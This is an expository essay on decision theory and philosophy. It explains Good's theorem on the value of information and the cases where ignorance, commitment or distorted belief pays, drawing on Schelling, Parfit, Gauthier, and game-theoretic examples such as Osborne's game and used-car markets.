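# Rational irrationality, strategic ignorance and useful false beliefs

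## Why accurate beliefs usually help, and the assumptions behind that

Rational irrationality, strategic ignorance and useful false belief are overlapping subjects in economics, decision theory and philosophy. They concern cases in which an agent achieves its goals better by believing something its evidence does not support, by choosing not to learn something relevant, or by having a tendency to act in ways that look unreasonable when each act is judged alone. These cases are exceptions to the rule that an agent with accurate beliefs usually chooses better than one without them. Decision theorists have proved part of this rule as a theorem.

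Blind grading is an everyday exception. A teacher who covers the names on a pile of essays gives up evidence, since a student who earned an A on the first essay is more likely than most to have written a good second one. Reading the names would take no effort. But as Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*, a teacher may give that first A more weight than it deserves. A teacher who expects to do so can grade more accurately with the names hidden.

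### Beliefs, ends and two kinds of rationality

An agent is anything that chooses among actions to achieve its goals. Its credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim, and its world model is its internal representation of the world and of how the world responds to its actions. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will occur.

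Fogal's *Reasons and Belief* describes beliefs as jointly forming a map or model of the world with two roles: beliefs change in response to evidence, and they guide action, planning and attention. Each role has its own standard. Epistemic rationality requires beliefs that fit the evidence, while practical rationality requires choices that serve one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) likewise treats "epistemically irrational" and "practically imprudent" as separate charges against a belief, and a belief can be open to one but not the other. Suppose a villain will torture a man's family unless the man comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The belief would be epistemically irrational, but the man would have a strong practical reason to acquire it.

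Wanting the belief would not be enough to get it, however. Fogal reports that nearly all philosophers agree that people cannot simply choose what to believe. People can choose what to look into, how much evidence to gather and how long to think. These choices can change a belief, but they don't determine what the person ends up believing. An agent that would benefit from a particular false belief therefore has to reach it through its own evidence, or have something else put it there.

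A false belief also differs from ignorance and from a disposition, which is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, though all three can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a commuter keeps missing the morning train. A clock that runs ten minutes fast would help by giving the commuter a false belief about the time. Covering the clock would help by leaving the commuter ignorant of the ten minutes to spare. The commuter could instead keep an accurate clock in plain view and adopt a rule of getting up when the alarm first rings, which changes a disposition and leaves every belief accurate.

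In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night. They note that the trick would lose its effect once the owner worked it out. A rule of getting up at once doesn't have this weakness, though the owner has to be able to keep to it. McKay and Dennett also do not count a cautious policy of action as a false belief when it involves no commitment about the facts. That seems right. If a rule or a gap in knowledge would bring the same gain, the gain is not a reason to believe something false.

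A belief is distorted if it departs in a systematic direction from what the agent's evidence supports. Such a belief may still be true by luck, so falsehood is not quite the right test of distortion.

Whether a false belief serves the believer also depends on who or what produces it. A commuter who sets their own clock fast is both the person deceived and the person who benefits. But natural selection favours whatever beliefs helped ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not they serve the believer's own ends. McKay and Dennett presume by default that selection favours true beliefs, because beliefs are tools for acting effectively, and they defend only a narrow class of exceptions.

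A designer, or anyone else who controls what an agent learns, may want something different from what the agent wants. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies this situation, in which a principal decides what an agent will find out before the agent acts. In one example, the principal expects a payoff of about 0.71 if the agent learns nothing and 0 if the agent learns everything. The principal benefits from keeping the agent ignorant, but the ignorance may not help the agent.

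### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A bettor who knows only that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse can calculate one probability that Eclipse will win, and a bettor who knows much more can calculate another. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, each figure is correct relative to its evidence, so it is unclear why the second is a better guide.

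The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

According to Good's theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects, by its current credences, to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. It expects to do strictly better unless one act would be best whatever the observation showed.

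The proof is short. Let p(h) be the agent's credence that the world is in state h, and let u(a, h) be the utility of act a in that state. An agent that chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility. Call that act a₀. The value of choosing now is

V(now) = maxₐ Σₕ p(h) u(a, h) = Σₕ p(h) u(a₀, h).

Now let the agent look first, and let e stand for any one of the possible results. After seeing e, the agent's credence in h becomes p(h | e), its old credence in h conditional on e, and it takes whichever act is then best. Averaging over the results gives the value of looking:

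V(look) = Σₑ p(e) maxₐ Σₕ p(h | e) u(a, h).

Multiplying p(e) by p(h | e) gives p(h, e), the credence that h and e both hold. So

V(look) = Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ p(h, e) u(a, h).

For each result e, the best act does at least as well as a₀, because a₀ is still available:

maxₐ Σₕ p(h, e) u(a, h) ≥ Σₕ p(h, e) u(a₀, h).

When we add up these inequalities over all the results, the left side becomes V(look). The right side becomes V(now), because the credences p(h, e) for a given h add up to p(h). So V(look) ≥ V(now), and the two are equal only if a₀ remains a best act after every possible result.

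Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income across the United States. It can apply one tax regime everywhere or choose the best regime for each state. Each state could still get the best nationwide regime, so tailoring cannot lower the total.

For example, a bet pays 1 for correctly naming which of two states holds, A or B, and an agent has credence 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B. Without further information, the agent names A and has an expected payoff of 0.75. Perfect information raises the expected payoff to 1, because the agent then always names the right state.

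Imperfect information falls in between. If a tipster is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever state holds, a tip of "B" lowers the agent's credence in A to about 0.43, and the agent switches to B. The bet as a whole is then worth 0.80. If the tipster is right only 70 per cent of the time, a tip of "B" leaves credence in A at about 0.56. The agent names A whatever the tip, so the bet is still worth 0.75 and the tip neither helps nor harms.

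The theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation. With the better tipster, there is a 15 per cent chance that A holds but the tip is "B", in which case the agent loses a bet it would have won by ignoring the tip. A 20 per cent chance that the tip turns a losing bet into a winning one outweighs that risk.

Similar reasoning applies to distorted beliefs. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.75 in A. An agent whose credence is 0.55 still names A, so the distortion does no harm. If the agent's credence is 0.40, the agent names B and holds a bet that is worth 0.25, judged by the evidence. In general, an agent with the accurate credence could also choose any act that a distorted credence recommends, so the distorted credence cannot recommend an act with higher expected utility, judged by the evidence, than the accurate one does. This holds as long as the distortion works only through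 the agent's own choice of act.

The result also holds for repeated choices. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves it for an agent that acts repeatedly on a growing history of observations, as reinforcement-learning systems do, and presents it as a simple case of a theorem by David Blackwell.

### What the theorem assumes

Savage thought the result almost obvious, because a person is "free to ignore the observation", in words that Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. Knowledge can do damage when ignoring it is not possible, or when ignoring it would not undo what the looking has done. Most useful distortions exploit a failure of one of these five assumptions:

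1. Other agents do not react to what the agent knows. The proof uses the same p(h) whether or not the agent looks, and h includes whatever other people are going to do. In a game, a player whose rivals know that it is informed may end up worse off.
2. Utility does not depend on belief. The term u(a, h) has a place for the act and a place for the state, but none for the dread or comfort that a belief brings.
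3. The agent's later self shares its aims and updates well. The proof has the later self maximise the same u, using the credences p(h | e). An agent that distrusts its own later choices, like the teacher with the essays, may have reason not to look.
4. Looking, believing and predicting do not change the facts that the agent's success depends on.
5. Thinking is free. Good's theorem does not tell anyone to check a tax return with every accountant, to use Ahmed and Salow's example, or to deliberate before braking at a red light, to use Neth's.

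The theorem also applies only when an agent is deciding what it will itself learn. Neth notes that the argument fails when one party decides what another should learn, so the principal's preference for an ignorant agent is not a counterexample.

Good's theorem also requires the agent to have exact credences, which is why Wheeler rejects the "received view" that information can hurt only in games. Some agents will say only that a probability lies between, for example, 0.1 and 0.9. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's result does not carry over to such agents under the plausible decision rules for them. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can have negative value for a cautious agent of this kind if the agent has to act on the signal and cannot ignore it.

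Ahmed and Salow challenge another assumption, that an observer can tell exactly what an observation has shown. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand that can point to any of sixty positions. A glance places the hand only to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, the viewer learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. Whatever the true position, the glance gives more support to the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. Suppose the viewer is then offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. Without a glance, both are bad bets and the viewer declines. After a glance, the viewer has a credence of two-thirds in the wrong answer, buys the losing bet and loses 60 cents. The viewer can foresee this and so should not look. As Ahmed and Salow acknowledge, the example rests on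 a disputed account of what people learn from inexact perception.

Failures of the fourth assumption are easier to find. Opening a door to check whether a baby is asleep may wake the baby. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) credit the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with identifying this kind of dependence as a separate source of failure.

Suppose that, in the bet above, looking lowers the probability of A from 0.75 to 0.60. An agent that does not look names A and expects 0.75. An agent that looks and then ignores what it sees expects only 0.60, because looking has already changed the odds. Following the tipster who is right 70 per cent of the time raises this to 0.70, which is still less than the 0.75 from not looking. Looking would be worthwhile only if the tipster were right more than 75 per cent of the time. The proof fails at its last step, because the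 credences p(h, e) now add up to the probability of h given that the agent looks, which differs from the probability of h if the agent does not look.

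## Becoming irrational to defeat a threat

Good's theorem assumes that other people do not react to the agent who is choosing. Threats violate this assumption because someone who makes a threat first predicts how the victim will respond, and the threat is usually worth making only if the victim is likely to give in. A person who would plainly refuse may therefore never be threatened, even if refusing would be a terrible mistake.

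### Commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such situations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The book's central idea is commitment, which means removing or penalising one's own later options to change what others do. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

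One of Schelling's examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to get it for $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so announcing a limit of $16,000 will not work. The buyer therefore makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is higher than $16,000. At $17,000, the buyer would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, which is worse than walking away. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling observes that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, and the bet makes the buyer's stated limit true without deceiving anyone.

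The tactic is useless if the seller doesn't learn of the bet, and the seller may be able to pay the third party a small sum to cancel it. The seller may also have made a similar bet against taking less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale even though both sides would gain from one.

Schelling also argues that being visibly rational can be a handicap. A man on a doorstep who threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A person facing extortion could become irrational by taking a drug that clouds the brain. Schelling lists this alongside measures that leave the victim rational, such as moving somewhere remote, getting a court to impound one's assets and breaking the hand that signs the cheques. He adds that England once treated paying off pirates on its coast as a grave offence, which could protect people in the same way. Each of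 these measures makes the victim less able to pay or, as with some kinds of chosen ignorance, less able to receive the demand.

### The robber and the drug

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit based a thought experiment on this suggestion. A robber breaks into an isolated house and hears the father of the family calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to start shooting the children one by one unless the father opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. If the father opens it, the robber may still kill the whole family so that they can't describe the getaway car to the police. If he refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that the threat is serious.

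The father has a drug that causes a short spell of extreme irrationality, and he drinks it. He reels about the room, says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, and in this state he is unlikely to note down the robber's number plate, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit gives no numbers, but some illustrative ones show where the gain comes from. Suppose that losing the gold costs the father 1 and that the killings would cost him 100. If he opens the safe, he loses the gold and runs a 10 per cent risk of the killings:

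−1 − (0.10 × 100) = −11.

If the drug costs him 3, for the damage he may do while mad, and leaves a 1 per cent risk of the killings, his total is

−3 − (0.01 × 100) = −4.

Refusing to open the safe while sane does no immediate harm, but it is worse than opening it if refusing carries a risk above 11 per cent. The risk is surely higher than that with a robber who would shoot a child to prove a point.

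The drug's direct effect, through the father's own choices, is bad. All of the gain is an indirect effect, through the robber's changed choices, so it depends on observability: the robber has to see that the father has gone mad. If the drug had no outward signs, the robber would treat the father like any sane man who refused. Suppose that this carries a 30 per cent risk of the killings. The father's total is then −33, far worse than opening the safe. If the robber notices the madness with probability q, the drug is worth

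−4q − 33(1 − q),

which is better than −11 only if q is above about 0.76.

Parfit later made explicit that the robber must believe the drug has worked. It might produce a characteristic look in the eyes, or the robber might have to watch the father drink it. A convincing pretence would be even better, since the father would not have to go mad. The robber also has to be someone who calculates. He might not leave if he shoots out of anger or can wait for the drug to wear off.

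According to Parfit, the father should take the drug on any plausible theory of rationality, and he calls the result "rational irrationality". One such theory is the Self-interest Theory, which holds that an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for himself or herself. Under this theory, taking the drug is rational, but what the father does under its influence is irrational. Sauchelli explains in *Introduction to the Collection* that this does not refute the theory, because the aim it gives people is that their lives go well, not that they always avoid acting irrationally.

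### Parfit against Gauthier

The philosopher David Gauthier agreed that the father should take the drug, but he thought that the mad acts were rational as well. He came to this view while trying to show that keeping agreements is rational. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. But the farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and once his crop is in, he will gain nothing by returning the help. His neighbour sees this, so he doesn't help him. Both would be better off if the first farmer could sincerely promise to return the help.

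Gauthier's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's aim is that his or her life should go as well as possible.
2. Other people can often tell what someone is disposed to do, and they exclude from their agreements anyone who would break them for gain.
3. So people do better if they are disposed to keep their agreements, even at some cost.
4. A disposition is rational if having it makes the agent's life go best.
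5. Acts that result from a rational disposition are rational.
6. So it is rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would be better for the agent.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit doubts that people are so easy to read, but he grants the point for the sake of argument. He rejects the step from a rational disposition to a rational act. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this step the Inheritance Principle, because acts are supposed to inherit their rationality from the disposition behind them. Parfit thinks we should judge the two separately, since it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

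Parfit's counterexample has two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One has a bomb and has made himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats whatever the consequences. He makes the other man his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave then makes himself a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. The bomber can see this, so he stops making them. One day, in a momentary lapse, the bomber demands a coconut and threatens to kill them both. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Becoming a threat-ignorer was a sensible gamble, but Parfit argues that it was irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut while knowing that both would die.

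Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational. He later changed his principle, and Parfit distinguishes three versions of it.

| Version | It is rational to act on a disposition if... | Refuse the coconut? | Keep a promise that one could secretly break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | the agent acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make life go better | Yes | Yes |
| (B) | the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made life go better | Only if its past benefits outweigh the loss | Yes, if being trustworthy has paid overall |
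| (C) | the agent has reason to believe that having it is making life go better now | No | No |

Gauthier meant (B) to deal with the coconut case, since a threat-ignorer who is about to die can see that his gamble has failed. Parfit then changes the case so that the disposition saved the man's life some years ago and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If he handed over the coconut, he would now go free. Yet (B) still implies that it is rational for him to refuse and die, because the disposition has done him more good than harm over his whole life.

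Version (C) avoids this result, but it gives up what Gauthier wanted to defend. Being trustworthy is useful while people negotiate an agreement. Once the other side has done its part and nobody would find out about a breach, trustworthiness is only a burden, so (C) implies that breaking the promise is rational. Gauthier might answer that trustworthy people can't break their promises. Parfit replies that the strength of a disposition may excuse an act but can't make it rational.

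The robbery raises a similar problem. Gauthier argued that the father's mad behaviour helps convince the robber and so serves the father's interests. To remove this benefit, Parfit supposes that the robber has watched the father drink the drug and knows what it does. Before the robber leaves, the father burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. These acts do nothing but harm, but they come from an advantageous disposition, so Gauthier's principle makes them rational. Darwall had suggested avoiding this result by applying the principle only to dispositions to follow some recognisable rule of conduct. But according to Parfit, Gauthier went on to call the drugged father's acts rational.

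Gauthier and David Lewis disagreed about nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliation would only cause more deaths. Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts this policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that there is no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong. Dworkin sided with Gauthier in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

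Parfit adds, in support of Lewis, that the intention to retaliate protects the country and that retaliation itself adds nothing to that protection. Similarly, the father is safe because the robber knows he is mad, whether or not he burns his manuscripts. Lewis also stressed that the puzzle is narrow. It disappears if a bluff would work, if retaliation is automatic or if uncertainty about the response is enough to deter the enemy. He thought the puzzle had nothing to do with the deterrence that the United States actually practised.

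Gauthier's early argument for his theory had another weakness. He pointed out that people who believed the Self-interest Theory would do better if they believed his theory instead. The Self-interest Theory therefore implies that they should believe his theory, and he concluded that his theory was true. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected, in a letter to Parfit, that if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, what it implies people should believe is no evidence for Gauthier's theory.

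Darwall suggests that Gauthier could start from an ideal of the rational person, whose dispositions maximise utility, and work out from that which acts are rational. Gauthier would then not need to assume the Self-interest Theory. But Darwall sees a tension in this reply too. If a disposition is rational because it serves the agent's ends, it is hard to see why we should not judge acts directly by the same test.

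Gauthier could also argue that people benefit from accepting his theory. As Parfit points out, that would be a practical reason to believe it, like the villain's threat against the family of a man who won't believe that 2 + 2 = 5. It would not be an epistemic reason, which is a fact that makes a belief more likely to be true. To conclude that his theory is true because people benefit from accepting it, Gauthier would have to assume that any belief about rationality is true if holding it benefits us.

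Gauthier himself rejected that assumption. He imagined a demon that rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that the beliefs would still be false. In Parfit's example, the demon rewards the belief that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie. Two people might also profit from contradictory beliefs, which could not both be true. Parfit is clearly right that the benefit of a belief isn't evidence for it, though it may be a good reason to acquire the belief.

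### Whether the father needs a false belief

The father's case is an example of a useful disposition, not a useful false belief. His madness does not depend on any mistake about the world, because the drug changes how he acts on what he knows. He can still know that the gun is loaded and that the robber will shoot. The robber, too, is correct in believing that threats won't work on the father.

Suppose instead that the father stays sane but sincerely believes that the lock has jammed and nobody can open the safe. If this persuades the robber to leave, the father avoids the loss from taking the drug. With the same 1 per cent risk as before, his total is −1 instead of −4. But the robber must also believe that the lock has jammed, or at least decide that he can't correct the father's mistake in time. If he makes the father try the lock, the safe opens and the father loses his protection. The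 drug, by contrast, protects the father even if the robber knows everything about his condition.

A lock that really has jammed, or a time lock that nobody in the house can override, would work better than the false belief. The father would again be at −1, provided that the robber could check the lock, and checking would only strengthen the father's position because, like Schelling's house buyer, he would be telling the truth. The false belief has an advantage only if the father has no such lock and the robber doesn't look too closely.

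It would also be hard to acquire. Parfit imagines a dying man who pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist has to make him forget the visit as well, because if he remembered where the belief came from, he would know it was false.

A false belief may still help someone acquire a useful disposition. Gauthier thought that people who believed retaliation was irrational could not intend to retaliate. Similarly, in the 1984 version of the coconut story, Parfit assumes that the slave can become a threat-ignorer only by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. Parfit thinks this belief is false, but it is about how to act, and the slave is not mistaken about the island, the bomb or the man who controls it. An agent that could acquire the same disposition while thinking it irrational, as the father does by taking the drug, would not need the belief.

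### Choosing a policy in advance

A sane father might get the same protection by resolving never to open the safe under threat, and keeping to that resolution. Some decision theories hold that this can be rational. In resolute choice, developed by the philosopher Edward McClennen, an agent adopts the best plan and later carries it out because it is the plan, even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh. In updateless decision theory, an agent follows a policy that specifies an act for every situation it might meet. It chooses the policy that does best by the credences it had before learning which situation it is in, and keeps to it whatever it learns.

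In the notation used for Good's theorem, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σₕ p(h; π) u(π, h).

Here p(h; π) is the credence that the world will be in state h if the agent follows π, and u(π, h) is the utility of following π in that state. The policy affects the credence because h includes what the robber does, and the robber responds to the father's policy. If robbers can see that the father would refuse, and this leaves only a 1 per cent risk of the killings, the policy of refusing is worth −1. The father can follow this policy without madness or a false belief, and it is better than taking the drug by 3, which is the disutility of the drug itself.

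The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle that tests this idea without any threats. A wealthy scholar will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if they sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm, and the payment doesn't depend on drinking it. Kavka thought that drinking it would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention. Gauthier thinks that a rational person would drink it. He argues that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube of toxin in their mouths if that was the only way to convince the scholar. Deciding to drink it would earn them the same million without the unpleasant night. Gauthier objects that Kavka's view requires rational agents to outwit their own rationality.

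The father, however, would find it hard to prove his resolve. Every sane victim wants the robber to think that he will never give in, so saying it proves little, and a robber who doubts him may shoot a child to test the claim. The drug has drawbacks that resolve alone does not, but it provides visible evidence. A policy of never giving in also needs evidence, such as a record of past refusals or, for a computer program, code that others can inspect.

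The deeper objection arises when the policy fails. Suppose that 99 robbers in 100 would leave on seeing the father's resolve, but the other one would carry on and kill the family if the father still refused. Before anyone breaks in, refusing is the better policy, with an expected value of −1 against −11 for opening the safe. Once the father knows that he is facing the exceptional robber, refusing gives −100, while opening the safe still gives −11 on average. Parfit asks of a similar case why anyone should keep to a policy that has failed. A defender of policies can answer that a father who would give in to the exceptional robber never had the policy of refusing. If robbers could see that, all 100 would threaten him.

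Both sides agree about every payoff. On Lewis's approach, the father could be right to adopt the policy and wrong to carry it out. Updateless decision theory does not evaluate the later act separately, because the policy already determines what he should do. Parfit's objection seems hard to answer if the father can still choose, since he would be choosing his children's deaths for a benefit he can no longer get.

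Two such policies can also conflict. Before the slave changed, the bomber on the island could have announced that he would carry out his threats even against a threat-ignorer. The slave would then have had nothing to gain by changing, and Parfit remarks that the bomber was foolish not to do this. If each man had adopted his policy without knowing of the other's, the bomber would have carried out his first threat and killed them both. Similarly, the house buyer and seller lose a good sale if each has ruled out the other's price.

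By 1994 Gauthier had moved partly towards Parfit's view. He now held that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if the agent expects to do better by carrying it out than if they had never made one. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help passes this test, because he still does better than if he had harvested alone. Someone who carries out a failed threat normally does not pass, because the threat has achieved nothing and carrying it out is a further loss. Gauthier therefore withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence.

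He made an exception for standing policies. A firm may gain so much from its policy of retaliating against price cuts that it should retaliate even when doing so loses money. But he argued that no such gains could make up for a threat that would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. A rational agent therefore cannot sincerely make such a threat, even when it would be the agent's best protection. By the same test, the father could not sincerely resolve to let his children die, so he would still need the drug.

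## Choosing not to know in games

The father would not have needed the drug if the robber had been unable to tell him about the threat. A threat works by changing what the victim expects to happen if he refuses, so, as Schelling pointed out, it has no effect on someone who never receives it. The same is true of a demand. People can therefore gain by making themselves unable to hear a threat or demand, as long as the other side finds out in time. If the father were deaf and the robber didn't realise, the robber might still wait five minutes and then start shooting.

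Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, study a bargaining game in which two players, A and B, can share 100 points. Each demands a whole number of points. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. If A goes first and B sees A's demand, A can demand 99, and B does best to take the remaining point. But suppose B announces beforehand that he won't look, and cannot change his mind. A then gains nothing by demanding 99, because B will make his own demand without knowing about it. If they settle on 50 each, B gains 49 points by refusing to look.

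The size of B's gain depends on which split the players expect. Once B has refused to look, any two demands that add up to 100 are stable, and Poulsen and Roos assume an equal split because it stands out. If custom gave A 80 points, B would gain only 19. In either case, B's beliefs are accurate, because A makes the demand he expects.

### Osborne's example

Not knowing the facts can bring the same kind of gain, even when nobody is making demands. Wheeler analyses an example by the game theorist Martin Osborne. The world is in one of two states, and both players start with a credence of one-half in each. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, while the column player chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell of the table lists the row player's payoff first, and ε can be anything from 0 to ½.

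| State | Row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| 1 | Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Top | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. Middle and Right each give the column player a positive payoff in one state and nothing in the other. If the row player plays Bottom, each is worth 1.5 to her on average, while Left gives her 2. If he plays Top, each is worth 1.5ε on average, while Left gives her 2ε. Left is therefore her best choice whatever she expects him to do. He can work this out, so he plays Bottom, his best reply to Left, and both players get 2.

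Suppose instead that the column player learns the state and the row player knows that she has. Her best choice is Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, since each then gives her 1.5 times as much as Left. The row player can't tell which she will choose, but against either one Bottom gives him 0 and Top gives him 1. So he plays Top, and she gets 3ε, which is at most 1.5 and is 0.3 if ε is 0.1. The row player, who still doesn't know the state, also gets one point less than he does when she is uninformed.

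Once the column player knows the state, Left is never her best choice, so the row player knows she won't play it. As Savage would point out, she is still free to ignore what she has seen and play Left. If she could bind herself to do so, she could look at the state and still get 2. Ignorance is a substitute for that commitment because it leaves her with no reason to play anything else. It doesn't require a distorted belief, since without looking, her evidence supports a credence of one-half in each state.

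### Why it matters who knows

The comparison above changes both what the column player knows and what the row player believes about her knowledge. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to comparing the equilibria of two separate games in this way. (In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.) He argued that both situations should be part of one larger game, and proved that if only one player gets better information in that game, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) explains that, in practice, this means information cannot hurt a player if the others are unaware that she has it.

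In Osborne's game, suppose the row player assigns probability q to the column player having seen the state. Bottom gives him 2 if she hasn't looked and 0 if she has, so he expects 2(1 − q) from it, while Top always gives him 1. He plays Bottom if q is below one-half and Top if it is above.

When he plays Bottom, she gets 3 if she has looked and 2 if she hasn't. When he plays Top, she gets 3ε if she has looked and 2ε if she hasn't. So for any given q, looking leaves her better off or no worse off. But his suspicion that she has looked hurts her, and she gets the least if he suspects her when she hasn't looked.

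A promise not to look therefore doesn't help her. If the row player can't check whether she has looked, she gains by looking in secret. He will expect this, and she will end up with 3ε. Her ignorance has to be observable, and she must be unable to end it before she acts.

She can do even better than with complete ignorance if she publicly lets a lottery decide whether she learns the state, and only she sees the result. If the lottery shows her the state with a probability q just under one-half, the row player still plays Bottom, and she earns 2 + q on average, or nearly 2.5. *The value of ignorance* (Kessler, 1998) finds a similar advantage in contracts, where one party can gather private information before the two sides agree on terms. With two possible states, that party benefits from the possibility that it is still ignorant, so it is never perfectly informed in equilibrium, even if learning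 more would cost nothing.

### How general the effect is

Information can help or harm almost any combination of players. Suppose two people guess the colour of a face-down card, which is equally likely to be red or black, and the second hears the first one's guess. If the guesses match, each person gets $2, right or wrong. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. Both people know who, if anyone, has seen the card, and their average payoffs depend on who has.

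| Who has seen the card | First guesser | Second guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Only the second | $1 | $4 |
| Only the first | $2 | $2 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |

If neither player has seen the card, the second guesser names the opposite colour and each has an even chance of $6. If only the second guesser has seen it, that player copies a correct guess and contradicts a wrong one, which helps the second guesser and hurts the first. But if the first guesser has seen it, the second expects a correct guess and copies it. Both then lose the chance of $6, so both would pay to keep the card face down.

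In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) give examples of information that benefits everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. They found harmful information even in coordination games, where one would expect shared knowledge to help. They exempt only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and only if the players share the same beliefs.

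Zero-sum games are an exception because, in equilibrium, a player gets exactly what their best strategy guarantees against any opponent. New information can't lower this guarantee, since the player can still use the old strategy. Information also raises the column player's guarantee in Osborne's game, from 2ε to 3ε, but her payoff of 2 without the information was far above her guarantee and depended on the row player playing Bottom. Shared beliefs matter because two people who disagree about the odds can both expect to win a bet against each other, so by their own estimates the game is not zero-sum.

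Information is also safe when the players agree on the best outcome. In *Positive value of information in games* (2001), Bassan and colleagues consider games in which, with the information, one outcome is at least as good for every player as any other. That outcome is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. But for any range of possible payoffs in which no outcome is best for everyone, there is a game in which some player would prefer to have less information. Osborne's game has this kind of conflict because the column player's best outcome gives them 3 and the row player 0.

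Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, studied small changes to a game, such as a slightly clearer view of a rival's move. They proved that in almost any game some small increase in a player's information would leave that player worse off, unless there are limits on how the game can change. This doesn't mean that a typical piece of information is harmful.

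### Cars and contracts

A used-car dealer usually knows which cars are bad, and the customer doesn't. Suppose half the cars are good. A good car is worth $8,000 to the dealer and $10,000 to a customer, and a bad one is worth $2,000 to the dealer and $4,000 to a customer. A customer who can't tell them apart would pay up to $7,000 for a car picked at random, but an informed dealer won't sell a good car at that price. The customer realises that only bad cars are for sale and offers no more than $4,000. At best, the dealer makes $2,000 on each bad car and sells no good ones.

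Warranties are the usual solution, but Wheeler notes that making the dealer as ignorant as the customer would also work. A dealer who visibly never inspects the cars values each at $5,000 on average and can sell all of them for up to $7,000, which doubles the profit.

In the used-car example, ignorance makes trade possible. It can also help a company avoid competition, as in an example from *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025). A government agency needs one of two internet systems but lacks the expertise to tell which. It publishes a report that bidders could use to work out which one it needs. If a small company reads the report, its best choice is to invest in the right system, which allows it to bid low. A large rival then bids low as well, and each company gets a payoff of 1.

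If the small company doesn't read the report, investing would be a guess, so it does better to bid high without investing. The large company can then bid high too. Each company gets 2, and the agency gets neither the low bids nor the tailored system it wanted. The small company can prove its ignorance by submitting its bid before the report comes out.

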